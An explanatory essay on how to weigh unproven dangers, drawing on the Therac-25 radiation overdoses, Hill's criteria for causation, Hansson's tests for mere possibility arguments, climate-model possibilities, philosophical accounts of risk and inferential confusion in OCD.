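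Two AECL engineers spent a day testing the machine and could not reproduce Malfunction 54. One of them reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. According to the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, AECL's staff also told him that they knew of no other overdoses, though the company knew of at least the one in Hamilton. They suggested an electrical fault, but an independent firm looked for one and found nothing. The hospital started using the machine again on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who felt "fire" on the side of his face and died within three weeks.

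### How Hager reproduced the fault

Hager took the machine out of service and worked through the accident with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. After much effort they got Malfunction 54 to appear, and found that it depended on how fast she typed.

After an operator entered a prescription, the software took about eight seconds to set a series of magnets. It was supposed to check for changes during that time, but a programming mistake made it stop checking after the first magnet. If the operator corrected the mode and returned to the bottom of the screen within the eight seconds, the screen showed the correction and the turntable moved to match it, but the beam kept its X-ray settings. The beam was too strong for the dose meters, which gave a low reading, so the operator saw an underdose.

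The next day an AECL engineer called to say he couldn't reproduce the error. Hager explained how quickly the engineer had to type, and AECL then produced the error on its own machine and measured a dose of 25,000 rads. So the company's day of testing in March had very little chance of finding the fault, presumably because its engineers typed more slowly than someone who had entered hundreds of prescriptions. The test was almost as likely to find nothing with the fault present as without it (a likelihood ratio close to 1), but the hospital resumed treating patients partly because of that result.

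The burns were strong evidence even while nobody could explain them, because few things other than a radiation machine can cause a radiation burn. Leveson and Turner think the first three injuries should have made AECL and the regulators suspicious. But each hospital saw only its own patient, and when hospitals asked about other injuries, AECL told them there were none.

In January 1987 a different programming error caused another overdose at Yakima. The software stored a number in a single byte, which can't hold anything above 255, and added one to it on each pass through a routine. If the number was not zero, the software checked the turntable. On every 256th pass the number rolled over to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator gave a command during one of those passes, and the patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. He died in April from complications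 of the overdose.

Finding one mechanism did not rule out others. An FDA official wrote that he was not convinced there were no more errors, and the regulator made AECL add hardware that worked independently of the software. One device cut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, and another blocked it unless the turntable was in the right position. These protect patients from any software error that produces a strong beam with the turntable in the wrong place, including errors nobody has found. Engineers had known about this danger before anyone was hurt. In September 1985, before four of the six overdoses, a consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended an independent check on the turntable.

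The Therac-20 also contained the error behind the Tyler deaths. A physicist at the University of Chicago noticed that one of these machines blew fuses whenever a new class of students began practising on it, and traced this to the unusual ways the students edited prescriptions. Nobody was hurt, because the machine's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

AECL's later safety analysis did allow for software failure. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to the same article, records that the company assumed a rate of 1 in 10,000 per hour for every kind of software event. Leveson and Turner compare this to assuming one failure rate for everything that can go wrong with a car.

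### Childbed fever and nickel

Hager could settle the matter by repeating the accident without a patient. Doctors investigating a disease often can't run a similar test. In the 1840s Ignaz Semmelweis worked at a Vienna hospital with two maternity wards, one staffed by midwives and the other by medical students, who also dissected corpses. Between 1841 and 1846 about 10% of mothers died in the students' ward and about 4% in the midwives', mostly of childbed fever. *Turtles all the way down* (Buis and van Roosmalen, 2021) reports that when the students moved to the other ward, the higher death rate moved with them.

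In May 1847 Semmelweis had the students wash their hands in a chlorine solution. The death rate in their ward fell from about 18% in April to about 2% in June. He suspected that they were carrying something from the corpses, but germ theory was decades away and he had no mechanism that other doctors accepted. He also published no full account until 1861, which probably weakened his case. Leading obstetricians rejected his findings, and Buis and van Roosmalen write that it took another fifty years to convince most of them.

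In *The Environment and Disease* (1965), the British medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed nine things to consider before deciding that an association is causal. One is biological plausibility, but he called it a feature that "we cannot demand", because it depends on what biologists know at the time. He quoted a nineteenth-century essayist who found it ridiculous to blame typhus on the vermin on sick passengers' bodies, though lice do spread the disease.

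Hill's best example was a nickel refinery in South Wales with about a thousand workers and pensioners. At national death rates, one of them would have died of lung cancer between 1929 and 1938, but sixteen did. Chance alone would produce sixteen or more about once in 50 trillion tries. Eleven died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, when even one death would have been surprising. Deaths from other cancers and other causes were about normal, and all the extra deaths were among men who worked in the chemical processes. The refinery had changed some of its methods in 1923, and nobody who joined after that developed cancer of the nose. Nobody had identified the substance responsible, but Hill doubted that anyone would hesitate to call this proof of a grave hazard.

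Hill did want a causal claim to fit the known facts about a disease, which is more reasonable than requiring a mechanism. A conflict with something people have good reason to believe is evidence against a danger, whereas not knowing how it could happen may only reflect how little people know. AECL told hospitals that an overdose was impossible, as though known facts ruled it out, but its safety analysis had left out programming errors.

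### The Russo–Williamson thesis

Some philosophers ask for more than Hill did. In *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, Williamson (2019) defends a thesis he and Federica Russo proposed in 2007, that researchers normally have to establish two things to establish a causal claim in medicine. The cause and effect must be correlated after allowing for other factors, and some mechanism must account for the correlation. Williamson's reason is that correlations can also arise from chance, biased studies and hidden common causes, among other things. Coeliac disease and HIV, for instance, became more common over the same period for unrelated reasons. He points out that WHO's cancer agency did not conclude from Interphone that mobile phones cause cancer, because the evidence of a mechanism was weak. Later cohort studies suggest that the agency was right to hold back. The thesis is now called Evidential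 Pluralism, and *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* describes its extension to social science and law.

The thesis is a weak reason to dismiss an unexplained danger. It requires good evidence that some mechanism exists, but researchers don't have to know its details. It also sets a high standard for "establishing" a claim, which means being confident that later evidence will not overturn it. Williamson accepts that people may sensibly act on a claim that falls short of this standard if acting takes little effort or money, or if doing nothing could be harmful.

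Smoking is the best-known objection to requiring a mechanism. Wilde (2024), in *A Dilemma for the Russo–Williamson Thesis*, argues that doctors had established that smoking causes lung cancer before anyone had established how. In 1962 the Royal College of Physicians considered whether a common cause could explain the correlation, concluded that smoking itself was the better explanation, and suggested public education and restrictions on smoking in public places. A defender could call these suggestions mere precautions. Wilde replies that mistaken suggestions would have wasted money and damaged public trust, arguably too much for precaution alone to justify them. This reply is not very convincing, because a mistaken education campaign would do little harm compared with an epidemic of lung cancer, so the campaign would have been worth running even if smoking had seemed fairly unlikely to be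 the cause. But the College also stated outright, and correctly, that smoking causes lung cancer.

The philosopher Donald Gillies has proposed weakening the thesis to require only a plausible mechanism. Other defenders answer that good statistical studies can themselves establish that a mechanism exists. If they can, the case of Hill's nickel refiners may satisfy the thesis even though nobody had found the substance responsible, but if they can't, smoking remains a counterexample.

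The two sides also disagree about when the benefit of handwashing was established in the Semmelweis case. Russo and Williamson hold that it wasn't established until a mechanism was known, while the philosopher Alex Broadbent thinks it was established earlier. Either way, doctors had enough evidence to wash their hands before anyone knew the mechanism.

### A mechanism but no observed harm

A mechanism without a pattern of harm can be weak evidence, because people are good at thinking of mechanisms. Buis and van Roosmalen complain that researchers can pick whichever biological explanation fits the result they got. Suppose experts can think of a plausible mechanism for 80% of real dangers and 60% of imaginary ones. Finding a mechanism then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.3, which would raise a 10% credence that the danger is real to about 13%.

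Even a real route from cause to effect may not make the effect more likely overall. *Responses to criticisms* discusses an example from the political scientist Rosa Runhardt, who suggests that researchers could trace how Joe Biden's election led to the continuation of a rule for expelling migrants, even though it had made that outcome less likely. Runhardt treats this as causation without a positive correlation, but defenders of Evidential Pluralism deny that the election was a cause. Someone assessing a danger needs to know whether the total risk went up, and a single route can't show that.

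A proposed mechanism deserves more weight when people have already observed most of its steps. Everyone who built two-mode radiation machines knew what the strong beam would do if the turntable was in the wrong place. The only open question was whether the turntable could end up in that position. At Brookhaven, by contrast, every step of the proposed strangelet disaster was speculative.

When there is no pattern or mechanism, people may still have a base rate or an analogy. Doctors have good reason to be careful with a drug that nobody has yet taken in pregnancy, because other drugs taken in pregnancy have harmed babies. If people have neither a base rate nor an analogy, the worry may rest on a bare possibility, which needs its own tests.

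### Demonstrations and safety arguments

Programmers have long had a version of this dispute. When someone reports odd behaviour in a program and says an attacker might be able to exploit it, many programmers want a working demonstration before they treat the report as urgent. They have some good reasons. A lot of odd behaviour is harmless, their time is limited, and every repair can introduce new mistakes. A demonstration also ends arguments. AECL had dismissed a physicist's question and a hospital's letter, but within two days of the second accident at Tyler it had accepted Hager's demonstration and measured the dose itself.

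The drawback of waiting for a demonstration is that the system stays in use in the meantime, and the people who notice a problem often lack the means or access to demonstrate it. The staff at Yakima had no means of investigating the software, and AECL later refused to let its customers see the code.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues for the opposite approach in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Coral, a security professional, tells a philanthropist named Amber that designers need a positive argument that their system is safe, resting on as few assumptions as possible. If a programmer learns that some input crashes the system, Coral would say the crash shows that the programmer's beliefs about the system are false, and that nobody knows what else the system might do. That would be a reason to fix the bug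 before anyone shows how to steal data with it, even though a crash is less serious than stolen data.

Coral's main reason is that an attacker does not choose inputs at random. She imagines a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10^2400 possible inputs, and supposes that 10^100 of these make it misbehave. Random inputs arriving at a billion per second would not hit one of them before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program might find one on purpose. By the rule of three, a record of random inputs without a failure would give a tiny upper limit on the failure rate, but that limit would not apply to the attacker. Coral adds that anything that steers a system towards unusual states has the same effect, even without an attacker. At Tyler, for example, practice had made the operator fast enough to trigger an error that slower typists did not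 trigger.

Coral also describes what a positive argument looks like. Where a programmer might claim that nobody can guess a password, she would make claims that people can check, such as that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy (as hard to guess as 50 coin tosses) and that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. Fifty coin tosses can fall in about 1,100 trillion ways, so the attacker's chance of guessing a given password is below 1 in 1,000. Anyone who doubts this can say which assumption they reject. Yudkowsky wants the same from designers of AI systems. He thinks they should build a system to stop after a set amount of self-improvement until a programmer has checked it, rather than rely on a guess about how fast it could improve itself.

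This approach catches flaws before anyone exploits them, but it is expensive and has no obvious stopping point. Amber suggests worrying less about exotic attacks and more about people who choose "password" as their password. Coral answers that designers have to address both, but that doesn't help a company that can only afford to address one. A positive argument can also falsely reassure people, as AECL's did.

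It is reasonable to insist on a demonstration when a test is easy, anyone can repeat it, and a failure during the test hurts nobody. If a customer reports that a web form crashes on long names, a programmer can try it on a spare copy in ten minutes, and if nothing happens, the report is probably mistaken. But if someone will be deliberately searching for the flaw, or the first demonstration would be the disaster, the designers should have to give a positive argument that the system is safe. A fault can become safe to test for once someone learns how to trigger it. Before Hager found the right sequence of keys, nobody had a useful test for the fault, and afterwards anyone could test for it safely with a dose meter. Engineers who can't reproduce a reported fault should therefore ask what the person who reported it did differently.

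### Evidence that needs no mechanism

- Patterns of harm, especially when the harm grows with exposure. Hill reported yearly lung cancer death rates among doctors of 0.07 per 1,000 for non-smokers, 0.57 for light smokers, 1.39 for moderate smokers and 2.27 for heavy smokers. A pattern counts for less if someone searched through many others to find it.
- Close analogies. Hill thought that after thalidomide and rubella had harmed unborn children, doctors should accept slighter evidence against another drug or virus in pregnancy. Analogies can also mislead. Arsenic causes skin cancer in people, but when Hill was writing nobody had managed to show this in any other animal.
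- Natural experiments, in which circumstances divide similar people into groups much as an experimenter would. In the London cholera epidemic of 1854, John Snow counted 71 deaths per 10,000 houses among customers of a company that supplied polluted water, and 5 per 10,000 among customers of a rival whose water was free of sewage.
- Structural reasons to expect trouble, such as an adversary's incentives. Some companies sent emails from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own, and assumed that replies would go nowhere. Somebody registered the domain and received bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. Nobody needed to predict that particular trick to see that strangers might want the messages and that nothing was stopping them.
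- Testimony from people with a basis for comparison. The first patient at Tyler had already had eight treatments, so his report that the ninth felt different was worth more than a new patient's would have been.

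## Telling a specific danger from one that could be alleged of anything

Some worries rest only on the fact that a harm could happen, with no pattern of harm, mechanism, base rate or close analogy to support them. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005) calls an argument based only on what could happen a mere possibility argument. Such an argument can count against an action (A can lead to B, and B would be bad, so we should not do A) or in favour of one (A can lead to B, and B would be good, so we should do A).

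Such an argument is sometimes decisive. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who puts a newly finished pistol to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Somebody warns him that it could be loaded. Nobody has any reason to believe that it is, but he should obviously put it down. Doing so takes almost no effort and might save his life, so the threshold p* = C / L is tiny and even a very small credence is enough.

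But people can invent these arguments without limit. Hansson observes that almost any action could start a social conflict that ends in a war, and so could doing nothing. Nobody can take every such possibility seriously, so people tend to consider the few that somebody has mentioned or that support what they already think. In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, Hansson adds that this selection is especially likely to be biased when only one side of a debate has resources or passionate supporters.

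### Two tests that need no probability

Hansson proposes two tests for finding the possibilities that matter to a particular decision. The test of alternative effects asks what else the same action could do:

1. Find a good effect, B′, that A could also have.
2. Compare how plausible B and B′ are if somebody does A. B′ has to be at least as plausible as B, or so similar in plausibility that nobody can tell them apart.
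3. Compare the stakes. Achieving B′ has to matter at least as much as avoiding B.
4. If B′ meets both conditions, the possibility of B is no longer a reason against A.

The test of alternative causes asks what could happen without the action:

1. Suppose that nobody does A.
2. Ask whether B, or something at least as bad, would be just as plausible as B is with A.
3. If so, the possibility of B is no reason to avoid A.

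Hansson states the tests without arithmetic, but arithmetic shows why they can work when nobody can justify a probability. Suppose A has an unknown probability q of causing a loss of L, and the same probability of bringing a gain of L. The expected change is q × L − q × L, which is zero whatever q is. Or suppose the loss has probability q with or without A. Then the expected loss is q × L either way, and avoiding A does not reduce it. Ord and colleagues dismissed the danger of dropping a pencil for this reason.

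If the two sides are exactly equal, they cancel out. Hansson points out in a note that this removes the objection to A but gives no one a reason to do A.

The warning about the pistol passes both tests. No possible benefit of pulling the trigger for fun could match the loss of the visitor's life, and if he leaves the pistol alone, he won't shoot himself with it. Hansson contrasts this with an argument for stopping research on tiny devices that carry drugs to a particular organ because they might prove toxic after many years of use. That argument is much weaker, since the devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments.

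### Implants, robots and the "nano divide"

Hansson's main examples come from the debate about nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre. In 2005 much of that debate was about devices that nobody had built or knew how to build.

Critics feared that nanotechnology would lead to brain implants for controlling people's behaviour. By the test of alternative effects, they also had to consider implants that would restore disabled people's use of their limbs and senses, which seem at least as plausible. Whether these matter as much depends on how one weighs a great benefit to some patients against tyranny that might reach everybody, and Hansson does not claim that the test settles this. In his later article on neuroethics, he makes the worry more specific. He sets mind control aside because he knows of no credible way for a machine to interact with more than a minuscule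 fraction of the brain's activity. But brain surgery sometimes changes patients' personalities, so he thinks it reasonable to ask whether deep brain stimulation, which treats disorders such as Parkinson's disease through implanted electrodes, could do the same when doctors use it on other parts of the brain. This worry concerns a particular device, a particular group of patients and a harm that doctors can look for.

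Another argument was that armies might attack with flying robots the size of insects. Hansson replies that armies could equally use them to spy, and that the robots might help to prevent wars if countries with reliable intelligence about each other are less likely to fight. A critic could add that terrorists might use the robots too, but spying robots would also make it harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson doesn't settle the argument. He admits that his claim about intelligence is controversial, but so is the critics' assumption that better weapons make wars more likely or more destructive. The test has at least turned a vague fear into two questions that people can study. Either possibility could still happen, even if the arguments for them are evenly balanced. In Ukraine, both armies have used small drones, though not insect-sized ones, for spying and for attack.

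The "nano divide" argument against nanotechnology was that it could widen inequality between people who have access to it and people who do not. Hansson thinks this argument fails the test of alternative causes. The world already has such divides in sanitation, food, medicine and computing, and any new technology that improves lives will probably create another. If governments refused to fund nanotechnology, the money might go to a different technology that had the same effect. He applies the same test to hopes. Supporters said that nanotechnology might provide cheap desalination, but biotechnology might do so instead. Without a credible outline of how nanotechnology would do it, this is an argument for research in general.

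The nano divide also exposes a weakness in the test. If every new technology makes the world a little more unequal, the supporters of each can say that the others would do the same, and inequality never counts against any of them. A factory owner who says that other factories will pollute the river anyway has a good argument only if one more factory makes no difference. The test has to compare the total harm with A to the total harm without it. When a danger comes from a whole class of actions, people may need to consider a rule for the class.

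The test of alternative effects has a different problem, because it treats "nobody can tell which is more plausible" as a tie. This is close to giving every story an equal chance, which ignorance does not justify. If implants were ten times as likely to enslave people as to heal them, the two terms in the sum would not cancel, even if nobody knew it. *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (Betz 2016) calls such symmetry arguments "weak and preliminary", because better information will make them obsolete. They are useful for deciding which possibilities to examine, but a danger that fails one of them may still be real.

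### Hansson's five steps

By 2011 Hansson had made the tests part of a longer procedure:

1. Search for mere possibility arguments that point in different directions.
2. Have scientists evaluate them. Some will turn out to be wrong, and others will become more specific.
3. Apply the two tests to those that remain.
4. Judge how serious the survivors are. Hansson looks for novelty, effects without limits in space or time, and interference with complex systems.
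5. Imagine looking back on the decision from various possible futures, and choose an action that would be defensible in retrospect.

The marks in step 4 identify dangers for which past experience is a poor guide and mistakes are hard to reverse. Chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer, had all of these marks. They were new, they spread through the whole atmosphere and stayed there for decades, and they disturbed a chemical balance high above the Earth.

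But an imaginary danger can have the same marks. In 1969 some people feared that "polywater", a supposed form of water, would convert all ordinary water into more of itself and end life on Earth. It would have been new, unlimited in its effects and disastrous for every ecosystem. Hansson recalls that chemists found its alleged properties highly implausible, and that researchers soon showed it did not exist. The marks measure only how bad a danger would be and how hard it would be to foresee, so scientists first have to check whether it is real.

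Hansson agrees with other critics of speculation that it would be ridiculous to ban all chemical synthesis because some new chemical might destroy the ozone layer. The same could be said of every chemical, so it is no reason to ban any particular one. Chlorofluorocarbons did damage the ozone layer, but this doesn't make him wrong, because the argument against them was specific to these gases. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that sunlight would break them up high in the atmosphere, releasing chlorine that would destroy ozone, and other scientists could test this.

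A specific worry can also become an unspecific one. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield published an article linking the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella, to autism, and this gave parents what looked like evidence. The data turned out to be false, and studies found that autism was no more common among vaccinated people than among unvaccinated people. Some campaigners still say that the vaccine could possibly cause autism. Hansson concedes that science cannot rule this out with absolute certainty, but in the same sense a child might get autism from riding a merry-go-round or eating strawberry ice cream. It is also just as possible that the vaccine protects against autism. The argument therefore fails both tests. Hansson adds that nobody has found a plausible mechanism, but the comparisons between vaccinated and unvaccinated people are much stronger evidence against a link.

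### What makes a possibility real

Hansson's tests help people decide which possibilities to drop, and philosophers of climate science have asked what justifies keeping one. Climate models are computer simulations of the atmosphere, oceans and ice, and all of them contain simplifications that their builders know to be false. The philosopher Gregor Betz therefore asks why anyone should regard the models' results as even possible.

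Betz distinguishes possibilities by what people have shown about them. Scientists "verify" a possibility when they show that it is consistent with everything they know, and "falsify" it when they show that it is not. For example, they can rule out a 50-metre rise in sea level from melting ice in Greenland, because Greenland has only enough ice for about seven metres. Many scenarios that people have described are neither verified nor falsified. Verifying a possibility does not show that it will happen, or even that it is likely.

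Many philosophers count anything as possible for a person if nothing the person knows rules it out. Katzav, in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, objects that on this definition, ignorant people have the most possibilities to worry about. He imagines a six-year-old who has built a world in the computer game Minecraft and wonders whether the six-year-old next door hacks into it and improves the graphics while the computer is off and disconnected. Nothing the child knows about computers rules this out. But it could not happen, and a child who took every such idea seriously would have no time for anything else.

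Katzav also thinks that Betz asks for too much. Scientists cannot check a climate projection against everything they know, because they cannot calculate the effects of many factors they know to be relevant. Under Katzav's own standard, a scenario must not be known to be false, and it must be consistent with knowledge that at least roughly captures how the system works. To meet the second condition, scientists have to show that the scenario could result from circumstances and laws or mechanisms similar to the system's actual ones.

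Katzav's example is the idea that carbon dioxide from human activity will delay the next ice age. In the 1970s and 1980s, nobody could have refuted a claim that the delay would be, say, 30,000 years, but the available models were far too simple to support such a claim. Katzav thinks such figures deserved no weight in practical decisions then. In his account, climate scientists accepted a delay as a real possibility once it began to appear in models that represented the main parts of the climate system, though still crudely.

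This standard is a good defence against false alarms, but it could lead people to miss real dangers. Some dangers come from poorly understood systems, where it is harder to show that any particular thing could happen. A poor model may also fail to reproduce a real danger. Katzav describes how, in models from about 2010, the Atlantic's main overturning current collapsed this century only when modellers added roughly ten times as much fresh water as the best estimates of what had caused past collapses. He says it would be irresponsible to leave this danger out of an assessment for that reason. The past collapses show that the current can collapse, just as the deaths at Hill's nickel refinery showed that something there could kill before anyone knew what it was. Demanding a worked-out route to a harm makes most sense when nobody has yet observed that harm.

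Katzav also allows for partial possibilities, some of which are worth taking seriously in research but not yet in practical decisions. That fits the flood example, where the owner had good reason to pay for a survey even at a credence far too low to justify the barrier.

Katzav wants scientists to treat most projections from the leading climate models as possibilities instead of giving them probabilities, because nobody can work out how far a model's past successes support its uncertain predictions. Dethier (2023) opposes this in *Against Possibilist Interpretations of Climate Models*. According to Katzav, Dethier objects that a simplified model can still be reliable and that critics have to show what is wrong with each particular probability. But even someone who agrees with Dethier has to decide which outcomes to give probabilities to.

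### A minimum standard for precaution

Under a precautionary principle, people should guard against serious harm before scientists have established whether it will happen. Such a principle needs a minimum standard of evidence. Without one, a conspiracy theorist could demand the removal of every 5G phone mast simply by alleging that the masts will kill millions. The philosopher Henry Shue calls this kind of standard an "anti-paranoia requirement". Defenders of precautionary principles agree that a threat has to be realistic but disagree about how to tell whether it is.

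Stephen Gardiner, for instance, would apply his version of the principle only when people lack probabilities or have good reason to distrust them, and only to realistic outcomes. These conditions are compatible if "lack probabilities" means having only vague or unreliable ones. Otherwise they seem to conflict, because any evidence that an outcome is realistic should also support some rough probability.

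J. Adam Carter and Martin Peterson raise the harder problem of how to combine a probability with doubts about the evidence for it. Suppose a model gives a 20% chance that an ice sheet will begin to collapse by 2050, and there is a 50% chance that the model is adequate. Multiplying the two gives 10%, which implies that people should worry less when they trust the model less. Carter and Peterson think this is backwards, because a bad model might miss something worse. One reply is that people should consider only the worst realistic outcome, and that weak evidence for that outcome does make it less worrying.

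Both sides have part of the answer, because multiplication uses only half of Ord and colleagues' formula. Suppose that without the model their credence would be 4%. Then the chance of collapse is:

0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.12

Distrust of the model has lowered the estimate from 20% to 12%. If the model's estimate had been 0.1%, the same distrust would have raised it to about 2%. Doubts about evidence are therefore a reason for more caution when the evidence was reassuring and less when it was alarming.

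A fixed minimum also seems to conflict with the threshold p* = C / L. If the possible loss is large enough, p* falls below any fixed minimum, and people using the formula would act on a credence that they would disregard under the minimum. Hansson's tests suggest a way to reconcile the two. A sufficiently far-fetched story usually has an equally plausible opposite, so the enormous loss in one cancels the enormous gain in the other. The minimum is then a shortcut for cases where nobody can find a difference in plausibility. It doesn't justify disregarding a small probability that someone has established.

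### Whether a doubt needs a reason

Philosophers have applied a similar demand to doubt in general. In 1868 the American philosopher C. S. Peirce criticised Descartes for trying to begin philosophy by doubting everything. He thought that nobody could really do this, and that people start from the beliefs they have and come to doubt one when they find a positive reason to. He later added that turning a statement into a question is not enough to make anyone doubt it.

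The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin applied much the same idea to everyday claims in 1946. Suppose someone says that the bird in the garden is a goldfinch because it has a red head. An objector may fairly reply that woodpeckers have red heads too, since the speaker might have overlooked this. But an objector who simply repeats that the evidence is not enough has to say what is missing. For Austin, the evidence must be enough "within reason, and for present intents and purposes", which does not normally require proof that the bird isn't stuffed.

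By this standard, "you can't prove that the vaccine never causes autism" is not a reason for doubt. There is also no reason to doubt that the new pistol is empty, yet the visitor should not pull the trigger. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes a similar case with even better evidence of safety. While looking for mislaid ammunition, he opens a revolver, checks it carefully and says he knows it is unloaded. Somebody then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger. Hansson thinks it would be reasonable to refuse and to give as his reason that he might be wrong.

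Hansson's explanation is that people cannot keep track of every uncertainty, so they treat many uncertain beliefs as settled for the time being. An engineer designing a new product questions a few parts at a time and assumes the others are reliable. When the stakes rise, a sensible person reopens some of the settled questions. Austin's wording allows for this, since evidence that is enough for putting a revolver back in a drawer may not be enough for firing it at someone.

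Higher stakes reduce how likely a danger must seem before a precaution is worthwhile, and here the precaution has no downside. But they do not make the revolver any more likely to be loaded. Hansson can refuse to let anyone pull the trigger while remaining almost certain that nothing would happen. So the reply to Peirce and Austin concerns what people should do, and leaves their point about belief largely intact.

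### Risk as more than probability

So far, we have judged how risky a danger is by its probability and its stakes. Some philosophers think this leaves something out. Duncan Pritchard compares two hidden bombs, and *Varieties of Risk* (Ebert, Smith and Durbach, 2020) discusses both and adds a third.

- Bomb 1 explodes if six particular numbers between 1 and 49 come up in the next national lottery. The chance is about 1 in 14 million.
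- Bomb 2 explodes if the weakest horse in the Grand National wins by at least ten furlongs (2 kilometres), the worst football team left in the FA Cup beats the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously speaks a full sentence of Polish in her next public speech. Pritchard stipulates that the chance is again 1 in 14 million.
- Bomb 3 is like Bomb 1, but the lottery numbers run from 1 to 99, so the chance is about 1 in a billion.

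Pritchard judges Bomb 1 to be much riskier than Bomb 2. On his modal account, an event is riskier the less the actual world would have to differ for it to happen. Bomb 1 will explode if a few coloured balls fall in a certain way, whereas Bomb 2 will explode only if a series of very strange events occurs.

Ebert and colleagues agree that the two bombs differ in some way, but they suggest a different measure. On their normic account, the risk depends on how abnormal the event would be, meaning how much explanation it would need. When a car won't start, the driver says "that's not normal" and looks for a cause. A monarch breaking into Polish would also need a special explanation, but a winning set of lottery numbers would not, because some set has to win.

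The difference between the bombs may be partly an illusion. Ebert and colleagues asked 105 people about Bombs 1 and 2. More preferred Bomb 2 than preferred Bomb 1 or had no preference, but most judged the risks equal, and only about a third thought Bomb 2 less risky. People may also disbelieve the stipulated figure. A bookmaker offered odds of 5,000 to 1 on a football result like the one in the story. If the three events were independent and each had that chance, the chance of all three would be 1 in 125 billion.

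Pritchard's account also has a serious practical problem. Suppose someone is about to drill into the wall of an old house and wonders about the risk of asbestos. If the wall contains asbestos, nothing about the actual world would have to change for asbestos to be there, so on this account the risk is as high as it can be. The person can therefore truly say that the risk is low only if there is no asbestos, which is what they are trying to find out. Pritchard has replied to this objection, but Martin Smith, one of the three people who raised it, argues in *An objection to the modal account of risk* (2023) that it still stands.

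The normic account avoids this problem, since abnormal things do happen, but both accounts have trouble with Bomb 3. It is about 80 times less likely to explode than Bomb 1, yet on both accounts the two bombs are equally risky, because one draw of the balls is as easy and as normal as another. Bomb 3 also comes out riskier than Bomb 2, which has a much higher stipulated probability of exploding. Anyone living near the bombs would have good reason to prefer the ranking by probability.

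The accounts also differ on how risks combine. On the modal and normic accounts, the risk that one of several things will happen is only as high as the highest of the separate risks. Suppose you can be late for work only if your car breaks down or you hit a traffic jam. If each risk is low, these accounts imply that the risk of being late is also low, which seems natural. Regulators reason like this when they disregard each risk below a fixed level. With probabilities this reasoning can fail, because small chances add up, as in the earlier example of 200 unlikely routes to disaster. Someone who used only the normic account would call that disaster no riskier than the riskiest single route.

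Ebert and colleagues do not want to replace probability. They suggest that the everyday idea of risk includes both probability and abnormality, and that people who seem to misjudge probabilities may sometimes be judging abnormality correctly. *A unified theory of risk* (2024) presents new criticisms of the modal and normic accounts and proposes an alternative.

Abnormality helps show whether a story is far-fetched, but it is a poor guide to whether people can safely ignore it. Smith, in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, uses normic risk to decide which risks people may ignore. Hansson's pistol looks like a hard case for this approach. If a pistol fresh from the production line turned out to be loaded, everyone in the factory would want an explanation, so the normic risk is low, but a visitor holding one should still put it down.

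## Checking whether the worry responds to evidence

Someone can adopt a specific, testable worry for bad reasons and keep it after every test finds no sign of the hazard. People call such a worry paranoid. In psychiatry, paranoia usually means an unfounded belief that other people intend harm, but people can make the same mistake about germs or asteroids. Here, a worry is paranoid because of how the person forms and keeps it, whatever it is about. For example, a woman who fears that the police read her letters may be paranoid in one country but have good evidence for her fear in another.

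A badly formed worry can still be true. A driver who thinks the car is unsafe because it is Friday the 13th is right if the brake line happens to be corroded. Knowing where a worry came from only tells us how much weight to give the worrier's word. Suppose an accountant suspects fraud at 90% of the companies that have committed it and at 80% of those that haven't. Her suspicion has a likelihood ratio of 1.125, which raises a 10% credence in fraud to about 11%. Her readiness to suspect fraud isn't evidence that the company is honest, so nobody should go below 10% because of it. And if she produces a bank statement with money missing, her colleagues can check it with the bank without relying on her judgment.

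Nor is there anything paranoid about imagining failures. Security engineers do it for a living, and then they check.

### Worries that rise whatever happens

Bayes's rule sets a limit on how a worry can behave. Before anyone looks for signs of a danger, these two sides must be equal:

credence now = P(signs) × credence after signs + P(no signs) × credence after no signs

Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that his flat contains a hidden microphone. He hires a firm that finds 80% of microphones and never reports one that isn't there. There is an 8% chance that the firm finds one, which would raise his estimate to 100%. There is a 92% chance that it finds nothing, which should lower his estimate to about 2.2%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by their chances, is 10%, the same as his original estimate.

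Now suppose the firm tells him the flat is clean, and he raises his credence to 20% because he thinks only professionals could have hidden a microphone so well. His credence would then have risen whatever the firm reported, so either he should have been more worried before the search or he has misread its result. Well-hidden microphones make up a larger share of the remaining danger after a clean search, as slow cancers did after the phone studies, but the total danger has to fall.

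### Inferential confusion

Psychologists have studied something close to this in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which unwanted doubts drive people to wash, check or repeat things, sometimes for hours a day. The Montreal psychologist Kieron O'Connor and his colleagues proposed that these doubts come from "inferential confusion", which means treating an imagined possibility as if present evidence supported it.

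A woman locks her front door, sees the bolt slide across and feels it catch. She then reflects that locks sometimes fail, that a neighbour was burgled and that she has been absent-minded lately, and she concludes that the door may be open. Her reasons may all be true, but none of them is about this door today, and what she saw and felt indicates that it is locked. According to *Biological, Psychosocial, and Microbial Determinants of Childhood-Onset Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder*, people build such stories from personal experience, hearsay, abstract knowledge and general rules, and come to distrust their own senses.

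Researchers usually measure inferential confusion with a questionnaire. People rate how strongly they agree with statements, for example that what might be there convinces them more than what they see. Scores rise with OCD symptoms, but people who already have the symptoms may agree because they recognise themselves in the statements, so experiments are more useful.

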